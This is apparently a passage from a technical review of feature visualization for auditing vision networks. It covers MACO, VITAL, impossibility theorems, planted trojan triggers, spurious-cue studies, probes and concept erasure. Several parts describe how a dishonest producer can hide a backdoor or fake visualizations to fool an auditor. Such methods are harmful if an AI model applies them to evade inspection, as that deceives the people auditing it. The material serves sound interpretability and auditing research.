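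A concept's absence from a visualization is especially hard to interpret when the unit is polysemantic, because the picture can accurately show one concept the unit responds to and omit the others. Examining directions, which are combinations of units, may help because a well-chosen combination might respond only to rifles, but the auditor would first have to find it.

### Combining visualizations with photographs

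Defenders of feature visualization can reply that it was never meant to meet the standard applied in these experiments. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization alone would not give a satisfactory understanding of a network, and recommended using it with other tools. Their dog-fur example shows how dataset images can correct a first guess based on a synthetic picture. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining visualizations with other methods, including dataset images.

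The occlusion study tests this advice most directly. Participants in its mixed condition saw five natural and four synthetic images, and they did no better than participants who saw nine of one kind. But because the total was fixed at nine, each synthetic image replaced a natural one. An auditor can look at nine of each and spend much longer on a difficult unit than the few seconds most participants took. The study therefore shows that a mixture isn't automatically better, but leaves open whether a careful investigator would benefit from a second kind of image.

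The combination offers less protection against a dishonest producer, who could use ProxPulse to change both kinds of picture at once.

### MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced the visualization method MACO because the standard method produces noisy, hard-to-read pictures of large modern networks. They found that the standard method's pictures of a vision transformer contained far more fine detail, or high-frequency energy, than photographs do. MACO prevents this by fixing the strengths of the waves that make up a picture at their averages over natural images, such as those in ImageNet. The search can still change the waves' phases, which people mainly rely on to recognize objects, so it can still draw recognizable shapes.

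MACO's pictures look more natural by several measures. In one test, Fel and colleagues ran six other classifiers on visualizations of a ResNet's classes. The classifiers assigned the intended class to 82% to 97% of MACO's pictures, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with the standard method. This suggests that MACO's pictures contain features that many networks associate with the class, not just patterns specific to one network.

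Fel and colleagues also tested MACO on 174 people, using a version of the occlusion task and last-layer units from three networks. MACO's pictures helped participants significantly more than pictures made with the standard method, which were not significantly better than no pictures. A vision transformer was harder to understand than the two convolutional networks, whichever pictures people saw.

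This is good evidence that MACO improves on the standard method. But the study had no group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether MACO works as well as top natural images, which were the hardest comparison for synthetic pictures in the earlier studies. It also tested only units that stand for whole classes, and MACO might help less with hidden units.

The main evaluation of MACO includes a "plausibility" score, which measures how far a visualization lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. This is the closest it comes to the layer-by-layer check by Geirhos and colleagues, which it doesn't include. On a vision transformer, MACO's visualizations were closer to the photographs than the standard method's (a distance of 1,097 versus 1,817). But an auditor can't tell whether 1,097 is close enough without knowing the distances between photographs of the same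 class and between photographs of different classes.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may need to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal some of what a model has learned, including misleading cues. An auditor looking for strange behaviour might therefore prefer an unnatural-looking visualization that reveals it.

### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moves further from activation maximization, the search for the image that activates a unit most. It starts with a set of reference photographs and searches for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in several layers. For a unit that stands for a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

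Suppose a channel responds to eyes and has four positions. On a photograph with one eye, its activations might be 0, 0, 1 and 9, while a synthetic picture covered in eyes would give 9, 9, 9 and 9. VITAL sorts both lists, compares them value by value and averages the squared differences, which here gives a penalty of 56.5. A picture with a single eye could bring the penalty down to zero, wherever the eye was. The penalty therefore discourages the repetition common in other visualizations.

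For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, which it computes with layer-wise relevance propagation. A unit that detects birds' beaks may have many reference images with grass in the background, and matching all their activations would put grass in the visualization. The weighting reduces the influence of channels that respond to grass but contribute little to the beak unit.

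Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three other methods, including the standard one and MACO, on several convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report, based partly on a study with human participants, that VITAL's pictures were easier to understand and described the units more accurately. They acknowledge that VITAL, like the other methods, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

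A good score on the layer-by-layer check would be less impressive for VITAL than for a method that only maximizes a unit's activation. VITAL explicitly makes activations in intermediate layers resemble those from photographs, and the check measures nearly the same thing. Tests of whether people can predict a unit's behaviour would be more informative.

VITAL also loses one of the main advantages of using synthetic pictures in an audit, which is that they don't depend on a dataset. If the reference images for a hidden unit contain no rifles, nothing would lead VITAL to draw one, even if rifles would activate the unit more strongly than anything in the set. A producer who used a push-up attack to change the unit's top natural images would presumably change its VITAL picture too, because VITAL would use the decoys as references.

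## Can any feature visualization be guaranteed to describe a unit?

Knowing which image activates a unit most guarantees almost nothing about how the unit responds to other images, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for an idealized visualization that is better than any real one. Their result applies to neural networks in general and even to some very simple functions. But it concerns the worst case, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often visualizations of real units mislead.

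### An ideal visualization

Geirhos and colleagues scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, so an image with d pixel values is a point x in [0,1]^d. A unit is a function f that gives each image an activation, also between 0 and 1. The ideal visualization reports

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

where x_max is the image that activates the unit most, x_min is the one that activates it least, and f_max and f_min are the two activations.

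The theory of Geirhos and colleagues assumes that the search finds the input that activates the unit most. Real visualizations contain less information, because the search stops at a local peak that may be well below f_max. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) shows that activation maximization fails to find the best input even for simple functions containing ReLUs, the max(0, ·) operations common in vision networks. Changing how the gradient passes through these operations led to considerably higher activations.

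"Understanding" a unit is a vague goal, so the theory is framed in terms of prediction. An observer sees the visualization Φ(f) and applies some rule D, which may be a formula or a person's judgement, to predict the unit's response to every other image. The theory covers three tasks: predicting the response exactly, predicting it within a small error, and telling whether it is closer to the unit's maximum f_max or minimum f_min. The experiments in which people chose between two photographs with extreme activations used an easier version of the third task.

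### Two units with the same picture

Proposition 1 states that some prediction is always possible. If the observer always guesses the midpoint between the two activations, then for every image x

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

If a unit's activations run from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 every time is never wrong by more than 0.5, and it doesn't require looking at the pictures.

Theorem 1 states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule D and every neural network function f, there is another neural network function f′ with the same visualization, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which the largest error over all images is

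‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

A small example shows why. Suppose an image consists of a single pixel value x, and two units have the following activations, with straight lines between the listed points:

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second unit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at x = 0.1 and their maximum of 1 at x = 0.9, so their visualizations are identical. Any rule must therefore make the same prediction p for both at x = 0.5. The two errors, |p − 0.05| and |0.95 − p|, add up to at least 0.9, so one of them is at least 0.45. If x = 0.5 stood for a photograph of a rifle, the first unit would barely respond to it and the second would respond almost at its maximum, but an auditor who saw only the visualizations couldn't tell which unit was which.

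Moving the two middle values closer to 0 and 1 brings the unavoidable error closer to 0.5. The proof reaches 0.5 exactly by using functions with flat stretches, where several inputs tie for the maximum or minimum.

Theorem 2 covers the easiest of the three tasks. Let m be the midpoint (f_max + f_min)/2, and let 1[f(x) > m] equal 1 if the activation is above the midpoint and 0 otherwise. For every rule D and every f that isn't constant, there is an f′ with the same visualization and at least one image x for which

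1[f′(x) > m] ≠ 1[D(Φ(f′))(x) > m]

At x = 0.5 in the example, the first unit is near its minimum and the second near its maximum, so either answer is wrong for one of them.

Both theorems judge a rule by its worst image, but a rule can fail on many images. The two units in the example are on opposite sides of the midpoint for every x between about 0.31 and 0.69. The average error can also be large. One network could stay near 0 for almost all images and rise only close to x_max, while another with the same visualization stays near 1 and falls only close to x_min. Any rule would then have an average error of about 0.5 or more for at least one of them.

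### Which functions can an observer predict?

An observer who knows what kind of function the unit computes can rule out some possibilities. Geirhos and colleagues work out whether this is enough for several kinds of function:

| Known about the function | Exact prediction | Prediction within a small error | Closer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| Neural network | No | No | No |
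| Neural network that is the best predictor for some data distribution | No | No | No |
| Piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) | No | No | No |
| Monotonic (only rises or only falls) | No | No | No |
| Convex (never above a line joining two of its points) | No | No | No |
| Limited steepness, with a known limit L | No | No | Only for small L |
| Affine, several inputs | No | No | No |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
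| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apart from some special cases, every function of that kind shares its visualization with another function for which the observer's rule fails, so the answer "no" does not rest on a single unusual example.

Knowing that a unit's function is convex helps a little. For example, x and max(0, 2x − 1) are both convex, and both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 their values are 0.5 and 0, so any single prediction must be off by at least 0.25 for one of them. This matches the theorem for convex functions, which guarantees an error of a quarter of the range, compared with half in Theorem 1.

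The result for affine functions is more surprising, because these are just weighted sums plus a constant. Take an image with two pixels and the unit

f(x) = w · x₁ + (1 − w)(1 − x₂)

with w between 0 and 1. Its activation is highest when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and lowest when the colours are reversed. This is true for every w, so the visualization doesn't depend on w. But if both pixels are white, the activation equals w, which could be 0.99 or 0.01. The picture shows the direction in which each pixel influences the unit but not how much it matters.

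This failure occurs because the search pushes every pixel to its limit. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization, which adds constraints to the search, could make affine functions predictable. If the search limits only the overall size of the image, as in the original method by Erhan and colleagues, the best image is proportional to the weights, so it shows how much each pixel matters. Real visualizations are regularized, so they may contain information that the ideal one lacks. But regularization doesn't provide a guarantee for neural networks in general, because two networks can respond identically to every image the search visits and differently to photographs, which is how the fooling circuit works.

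The limit on steepness, called the *Lipschitz constant*, is the most an activation can change per unit of change in the input. In the one-pixel example, suppose the observer knows that L is 1.5. The activation at x = 0.5 can have risen by at most 0.6 from the minimum at 0.1 and must be within 0.6 of the maximum at 0.9, so it is between 0.4 and 0.6. With L = 2.5, it could be anything from 0 to 1. In general, knowing L stops helping once

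L · |x_max − x_min| ≥ 2(f_max − f_min)

### How much the worst case matters

The theorems show that misleading counterparts exist, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues accept this limit, but argue that their counterexamples are simple functions and belong to large families, so one can't dismiss them as oddities that a network would never learn. They leave open how often networks do learn such functions, which depends on the data and the training method.

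People did better than chance in the experiments, which suggests that misleading counterparts aren't typical. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorems, because a rule that suits some functions must fail for others with the same visualizations, and the observer can't know in advance which kind they face. The logic is correct, but it matters in practice only if those other functions occur in real networks. The experiments drew many of their units at random, so the participants' success is evidence about ordinary units, and the theorems don't refute it.

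An auditor also knows more than the theorems assume. "Black box" here means that the observer assumes nothing about the function, and doesn't refer to access. An auditor who can run the model and read its activations can measure a unit's response to a photograph instead of predicting it. They would then use the visualization to choose which photographs to try, and the theorems don't show that it is a poor guide for this.

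The worst case deserves more weight when the producer may be dishonest, because the producer can choose a misleading unit on purpose, however rarely ordinary training creates one. Fooling circuits and Gradient Slingshots show how to build such a unit, which the theorems don't. Showing the auditor more pictures wouldn't restore the guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ very near them, and they extend the argument to the natural images that activate a unit most strongly.

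### What a random sample can guarantee

This reasoning does not discredit ordinary testing, even though a network could classify every test photograph correctly and fail on all others. Testing is informative because the photographs are a random sample, which permits a statistical guarantee. The inputs that activate a unit most do not permit one, because they are about as far from a random sample as possible.

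Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive guarantees of this statistical kind for labels such as "rifle". They measure how well a unit's activations match the presence of a concept in n randomly drawn images, and then bound the difference between this score and the true score over all images from the same source. If the score is AUROC, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

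√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where ρ is the share of the n images that show the concept.

If an auditor wants 95% confidence and has 10,000 images, 10 of which show rifles, the bound is about 0.43, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. With only 3,000 images, half of them showing rifles, the bound is about 0.05. Checking 1,000 concepts at once would make the bound about 1.7 times as wide.

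Other scores need fewer images but can be less informative. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged fastest, even for a concept that appeared in 0.1% of images. But their simulated unit, which responded to 90% of the images with that concept, had a lower accuracy (95.1%) than a unit that never responded would have had (99.9%), because it also responded to many images without the concept.

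The guarantee requires correct concept labels for the images and covers only images from the source that the auditor sampled. It also applies only to concepts the auditor has listed, so it does not cover rifles, for example, unless the auditor thought to include them.

### Building more structure into the network

Geirhos and colleagues say researchers could either abandon activation maximization for something very different or build networks whose structure justifies stronger assumptions. They suggest that units might be easier to interpret if they behaved more like linear functions.

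In an appendix, they tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using the human interpretability scores that Zimmermann and colleagues collected. For each unit, they started the visualization search from 20 highly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. For a perfectly linear unit, it wouldn't turn at all. Units whose gradient turned less at the very start of the search tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001).

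This is weak support, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary. The relation faded when they included more of the 512 steps. They also measured how far the whole search strayed from a straight line between its start and end, and found no relation with interpretability (a correlation of 0.02). Their table also shows that linearity alone wouldn't be enough, because even an affine function of several pixels has no guarantee unless the search includes suitable constraints.

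### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is a more developed way to impose structure. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each photograph, while adversarial training reduces the error on the worst slightly altered version of it:

minimize over θ: average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

where θ stands for the weights, x is a photograph with label y, δ is the alteration, and ε limits its size.

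Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that adversarial training makes synthetic visualizations much more recognizable. They maximized units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 networks, starting from noise or photographs, without any of the usual regularization. For the ordinary network, the results often looked meaningless or still resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, each unit showed a recognizable pattern that stayed the same across starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

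In another experiment, they altered one photograph until its activations across the whole layer nearly matched those of a second photograph. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph could still look like the original, but with the adversarially trained network it came to resemble the second photograph. Similar activations are therefore better evidence of similar content in the adversarially trained network, although this doesn't establish how any single unit responds.

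Omitting regularization helps an auditor because, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, the picture then depends only on the model. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) later relied on their finding, using plain gradient steps to visualize adversarially trained models but a special visualization library for ordinary ones.

Recognizable pictures may still be unfaithful, and later evidence on this is mixed. In the nine-model comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an advantage with synthetic pictures over the ordinary ResNet-50 and every other network tested with them except GoogLeNet, which suggests that its pictures really are more informative. But GoogLeNet had no adversarial training, so a visualization method that suits the network well may achieve as much. Zimmermann and colleagues also didn't run their harder task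 on the adversarially trained network, so its advantage may be limited to the most extreme photographs. Geirhos and colleagues didn't apply their layer-by-layer check to an adversarially trained network either.

Adversarial training also doesn't provide the guarantee that the theory offers for functions of limited steepness. Suppose x_min and x_max differ by the full brightness scale in at least one pixel. Knowing the steepness limit L then helps only if L is less than twice the unit's range. Moving such a unit by half its range would require changing at least one pixel by more than a quarter of the scale, or about 64 of 255 levels. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues manipulated was trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels. It was also much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, so a producer would probably need a strong reason to accept even this limited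 constraint.

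## When does failing to see a concept show that the model lacks it?

The absence of rifles from a model's feature visualizations is evidence that the model has no rifle detector only if such a detector would probably have produced a picture of a rifle. In several experiments, researchers planted a flaw in a network, and explanations often failed to reveal it even though nobody had tampered with them. Visualizations that don't show a concept are therefore fairly weak evidence that an honest producer's model lacks it, and they may be no evidence at all if the producer is dishonest.

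### How much a clean result should change an auditor's mind

Two probabilities determine how much an auditor learns from a clean set of pictures. One is the miss rate m, the probability of a clean set if the model has the concept. The other is the probability c of a clean set if the model lacks it. If the auditor starts with a probability p that the model has the concept, Bayes' rule gives

P(present | clean) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·c)

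Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models can detect rifles, so p is 20%. The pictures fail to show a rifle for 30% of those models and never show one for models without a rifle detector, so m is 0.3 and c is 1. The auditor gets 60 clean results from models with the concept and 800 from models without it. After a clean result, the probability that the model can detect rifles is 60/860, or about 7%.

The result changes if some producers hide the concept so well that the pictures never show it:

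| Share of producers with the concept who hide it | Clean results with the concept | Clean results without it | Probability of the concept after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 800 | 7% |
| Half | 130 | 800 | 14% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

If every producer whose model has the concept hides it, the auditor's probability that the model has the concept stays at 20%. Better pictures would not help much against hiding. If half of these producers hide the concept and a new method cuts the miss rate for the others from 30% to 5%, the final probability only falls from 14% to about 12%. Without hiding, the same improvement would lower it from 7% to about 1%.

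False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence, because they make clean results rarer among models without the concept. If half of those models produced a picture that looked like a rifle, the 7% in the first row would rise to 13%.

An auditor could try to reduce the miss rate by using several methods. If three methods each missed 30% of rifle detectors independently, all three would miss only 2.7% of them. But methods often miss a concept for the same reason. For example, the auditor may have applied all of them to the same units, none of which detects rifles. In that case, finding nothing with the second and third methods adds almost no evidence that the model lacks a rifle detector.

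### Missing a concept without any deception

The auditor may not have visualized the right direction. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000 single-unit pictures but an unlimited number of directions, so auditors need a way to choose which directions to visualize. Many use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested how well this works for vision models. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2, another widely used vision model. The images were bird photographs labeled for attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labeled for objects. For each label, they looked for the feature, or group of up to three features, that was active on the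 images with that label. They also trained a simple classifier on the original representation as an upper limit.

With CLIP and the bird photographs, every sparse autoencoder stayed well below that limit. A simple classifier could read much of the information about the birds from CLIP, but no small group of autoencoder features captured it. An auditor who looked only at pictures of those features could miss a concept because the autoencoder had failed to isolate it before any pictures were made.

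Klotz and colleagues list three known ways this can happen. An autoencoder may split a concept into several features, such as one for stripes and one for bellies instead of one for striped bellies. It may merge concepts that usually occur together. Or a general feature may fail to activate on cases that more specialized features cover, so that a "rifle" feature does not activate on hunting rifles.

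Using more features does not reliably solve this problem. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped, and checked whether the features for that attribute switched on or off as they should. For one common type of autoencoder, larger versions matched the bird labels better but responded much worse to these edits. They recommend a moderate number of features.

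A network may also spread a concept over many units, each responding only slightly. Suppose that a rifle in the image raises the activation of each of 100 units by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the activations are otherwise independent and normally distributed. Each unit alone would have an AUROC of about 0.56 for rifles, hardly better than chance, and its feature visualization would probably show something else. The sum of all 100 activations would have an AUROC of about 0.92.

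If a rifle detector is polysemantic, its picture may show only another concept to which it responds more strongly.

Finally, the picture may contain the concept without the viewer recognizing it. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that some features its autoencoder learned have unclear visual patterns. Photographs can be hard to interpret too. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), looking at the natural images that most activate a feature works if the feature responds to a particular place in the image, but may fail otherwise.

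### Planted trojans

To estimate how often pictures miss a concept, researchers need networks that they know contain it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made one by planting 12 *trojans* in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a deliberately trained flaw that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a certain trigger. They planted each trojan by altering or relabelling at most about one in 1,500 of the training images.

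| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch in the image | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| The style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to generate pictures of whatever would trigger each wrong answer. For each trojan, they kept the best ten of 100 pictures per method. A thousand people took part, in groups of 100. Each group saw the pictures from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

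No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. Feature visualization with Fourier coefficients, the standard technique of Olah and colleagues, showed no convincing sign of success. But pictures of the same output units were among the most useful when they were made with a small pattern-generating network. Whether people saw a trigger therefore depended partly on how the researchers made the picture, not only on what the tested model had learned.

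The results for hidden units matter more for an audit. Casper and colleagues also visualized the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most strongly pushed the network towards the wrong answer. These pictures were less helpful than those of the output unit. They think this is because networks usually recognize a trigger through a pattern across several units, and because many of the pictures showed things unrelated to the trojan.

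The group that saw pictures from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. The gain would probably have been much larger if the methods had missed triggers independently, though the extra pictures may also have distracted people.

A later report gives the best result in this experiment as 49%. If everyone who failed to recognize a trigger guessed at random, about 42% of people recognized it and 58% missed it. With that miss rate, a clean result in the invented example would lower the probability from 20% only to about 13%.

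This figure is a rough guide at best. An audit is harder than the experiment because the auditor would not have a list of eight options that includes the answer, though an auditor could spend far longer on each picture than a survey participant. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so accidental flaws may be harder to find.

### A competition to find secret triggers

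Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the 49% in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. They invited other researchers to do better on the same network, and one entry set a new record in the test with human participants. The competition also included four more trojans, and entrants could use any method to try to identify their secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

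Five entries made 20 guesses between them, and 15 were right. Two entries identified all four triggers, which shows that experts can find a hidden concept without a list of options. But the entrants knew that the trojans existed and which wrong answer each one caused, which an auditor usually wouldn't know.

Both of the fully successful entries also compared the network with one that had no trojans. One of them, TextCAVs, turns the name of a concept into a direction in the network's activation space and measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. It then looks for concepts that matter much more to the suspect network than to the clean one. An auditor needs a trustworthy comparison model to do this, and the method can find only concepts on its word list.

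Some of the wrong guesses show how a stronger concept can mask a weaker one. One entry guessed boxing gloves for the trojan that made the network answer "punching bag", and a barrel for the one that made it answer "drum". These are plausible features of the real classes, and they seem to have masked the planted ones. The Prototype Generation team, which submitted another entry, found that simply maximizing an output unit tended to favour a class's natural features over trojans. They changed the objective to counter this, but the problem did not disappear.

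For every patch and natural-object trojan among the original 12, at least one method from the benchmark or the competition succeeded. Style triggers remain very hard to find. A single miss rate for feature visualization would hide this difference, so an auditor would need to know the miss rate for the kind of concept they are worried about.

### Unusual training and spurious cues

Trojans are only one kind of hidden flaw. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained or collected 24 ResNet-50 networks with various abnormalities and compared them with 12 normal ones. They tested four kinds of saliency map and one form of feature visualization, the *caricature*. A caricature starts from a photograph x and searches for a new image x′ that activates a whole layer in the same direction:

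caricature(x) = arg max over x′ of g(x′) · g(x)

where g gives the layer's activations. Denain and Steinhardt counted an abnormal network as detected if its pictures differed from those of the normal networks more than any normal network's pictures did.

Caricatures detected all six networks with trojans (five of six under one alternative measure of image difference), but only one of the four networks that had learned to rely on a number printed in the corner of the training images. Integrated gradients, a type of saliency map, detected all four of those networks but only one of the six with trojans.

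The caricatures detected none of the three networks trained without any images of one class, such as backpacks. Even when Denain and Steinhardt used photographs from the missing class, the caricatures hardly distinguished them from other photographs, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.67 depending on the layer and class. Networks trained with and without labelled backpacks therefore produced about equally normal pictures. In Bayes' rule, m and c were close, so an auditor would learn little from the pictures about whether training had included backpacks.

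Denain and Steinhardt made the test easy by using normal networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They argue that failures on it are therefore more informative than successes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether people can discover a misleading cue without being told about it. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they linked one class to an irrelevant cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Before testing any explanation, they confirmed that the networks relied on the cue by requiring that adding it to an image change the answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a normal network.

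Adebayo and colleagues did not test feature visualization. They tested saliency maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies as example images. In a study with 200 people, they told some participants about possible misleading cues but not others. Participants then rated how willing they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings:

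| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Misled network, not told | Misled network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the misled network. The other explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3 among participants who had not been warned, but a rating of 3 means doubt and would not stop a deployment. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal network by the same amount.

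The saliency maps also produced false alarms, highlighting a hospital tag added to an image even in networks that did not use the tag. One of the study's automatic measures, which compares saliency maps from misled and normal networks on images without the cue, is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user to the problem. But when the cue was the tag, the maps from three of the four saliency methods had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or close to weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. The maps differed, but a user without a normal network for comparison could not have noticed.

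*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation by how well they reveal such cues.

### Why only a positive finding is easy to check

If a feature visualization shows a rifle, an auditor can check it against photographs with and without rifles. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats the features an autoencoder finds as hypotheses to test further.

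These tests are necessary because a synthetic picture can work for reasons unrelated to what a person sees in it. In another experiment, Casper and colleagues generated small patches that made a network mistake photographs of clothing for things seen in traffic, such as fire engines. Most of these patches worked on more than half of the clothing photographs. The researchers then searched a large collection for natural images to which the network responded similarly, and tried those as patches. Only one of the 1,000 they chose worked on at least half of the photographs.

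A producer can also fake the presence of a concept, as Bareeva and colleagues did when they made the visualization of a wolf spider unit show a Dalmatian. A producer might do this to convince an auditor that a model recognizes something it should, such as pedestrians. ProxPulse could also be used this way, although in their direct comparison on the wolf spider unit, its pictures looked less like a Dalmatian and it reduced accuracy more than their own method. The auditor can expose the deception by running images of real pedestrians through the model and checking whether the unit responds.

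The claim that nothing in a model detects rifles has no comparable test, because it covers every direction in every layer and more complicated combinations of units. Testing the units whose pictures look harmless doesn't establish the claim, because the detector may be somewhere else.

Visualizations are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to test for, but those are also the concepts whose apparent absence is hardest to check.

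Auditors can also search for unknown cues with counterfactual images, which are versions of an image altered to change the model's answer, so a person can see what made the difference. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines them with feedback from a teacher to correct misleading associations. It reports better results than other correction methods on five datasets, without needing to know the misleading cue in advance. Auditors therefore depend less on guessing which cues to look for, though they would still miss a cue that never appears in the generated images.

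### Other evidence that a concept is absent

Once the auditor has named a concept, three other kinds of evidence are available:

| Evidence | What it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing the concept doesn't change the model's answers | The answers don't depend on the concept in images like those tested | The concept matters in other images or in combination with something else |
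| A linear probe can't detect the concept in a layer | The layer doesn't contain the concept in a simple form | The layer contains it in a more complicated form, or another layer contains it |
| Erasing the concept from a layer doesn't change the answers | Later layers don't need the erased information for these answers | They use other traces of the concept |

A *behavioural test* is the most direct check. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, confirmed that a model relied on a cue by adding the cue to images and counting how often the model's answer changed. If an auditor draws 300 rifle images at random and none produces the suspicious behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 1% of such images.

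The test can fail if the concept matters only in a particular context. In the network with 12 trojans, adding a green star produced the answer "orangutan" in 98% of cases, but only when the image showed a wallet. Only about one in 1,000 ImageNet photographs shows a wallet, so an auditor who pasted green stars into randomly chosen photographs would probably conclude that the stars had no effect.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that the auditor trains on a layer's activations. From labelled images, it learns weights w and a constant b so that

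w · g(x) + b

is high for images with the concept and low for the others. The auditor then tests it on new images. Unlike a feature visualization, a probe can combine all the units in a layer, so it can find a concept that the network has spread over many of them. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone recognizes a picture. The classifier that Klotz and colleagues used as an upper limit was a probe of this kind.

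A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about the concept, or about something that often appears with it. If most of the rifle photographs show soldiers, the probe may have learned to detect uniforms. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have had too few images or the network may encode the concept in a way that a weighted sum can't capture.

### Erasing a concept

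*Concept erasure* removes information about a concept from a layer's activations and changes everything else as little as possible. An auditor can then run the rest of the network on the edited activations and see whether its answers change. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the best-known method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that this method achieves *linear guardedness*. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means the average activations are the same with and without the concept. No linear predictor of the concept can then achieve a lower expected loss, under the usual convex training losses, than one that ignores the activations.

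LEACE replaces the activations g by

r(g) = g − W⁺PW(g − μ)

where μ is the average activation and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that lies along the direction in which images with and without the concept differ on average, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula therefore removes at most one direction, and it needs no labels for new images once the auditor has calculated it from labelled ones.

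A variant called Oracle LEACE uses the label of every image. Suppose that 10% of images show rifles and that a unit's activation averages 5 on these and 1 on the rest, for an overall average of 1.4. Oracle LEACE subtracts 3.6 from the unit's activation on every rifle image and adds 0.4 on every other image. Both groups then average 1.4, and the differences between images within each group stay the same.

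After erasure, a unit can have the same average on images with and without a concept and still carry information about the concept. Suppose a unit has the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 on four rifle images and 0 on all other images. Both averages are 0, but the unit ranks three of the four rifle images above all the others, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out this limit of linear guardedness. It also distinguishes equal averages over all images from equal averages within each class of the model's task. Averages that match overall can still differ among outdoor photographs, for example.

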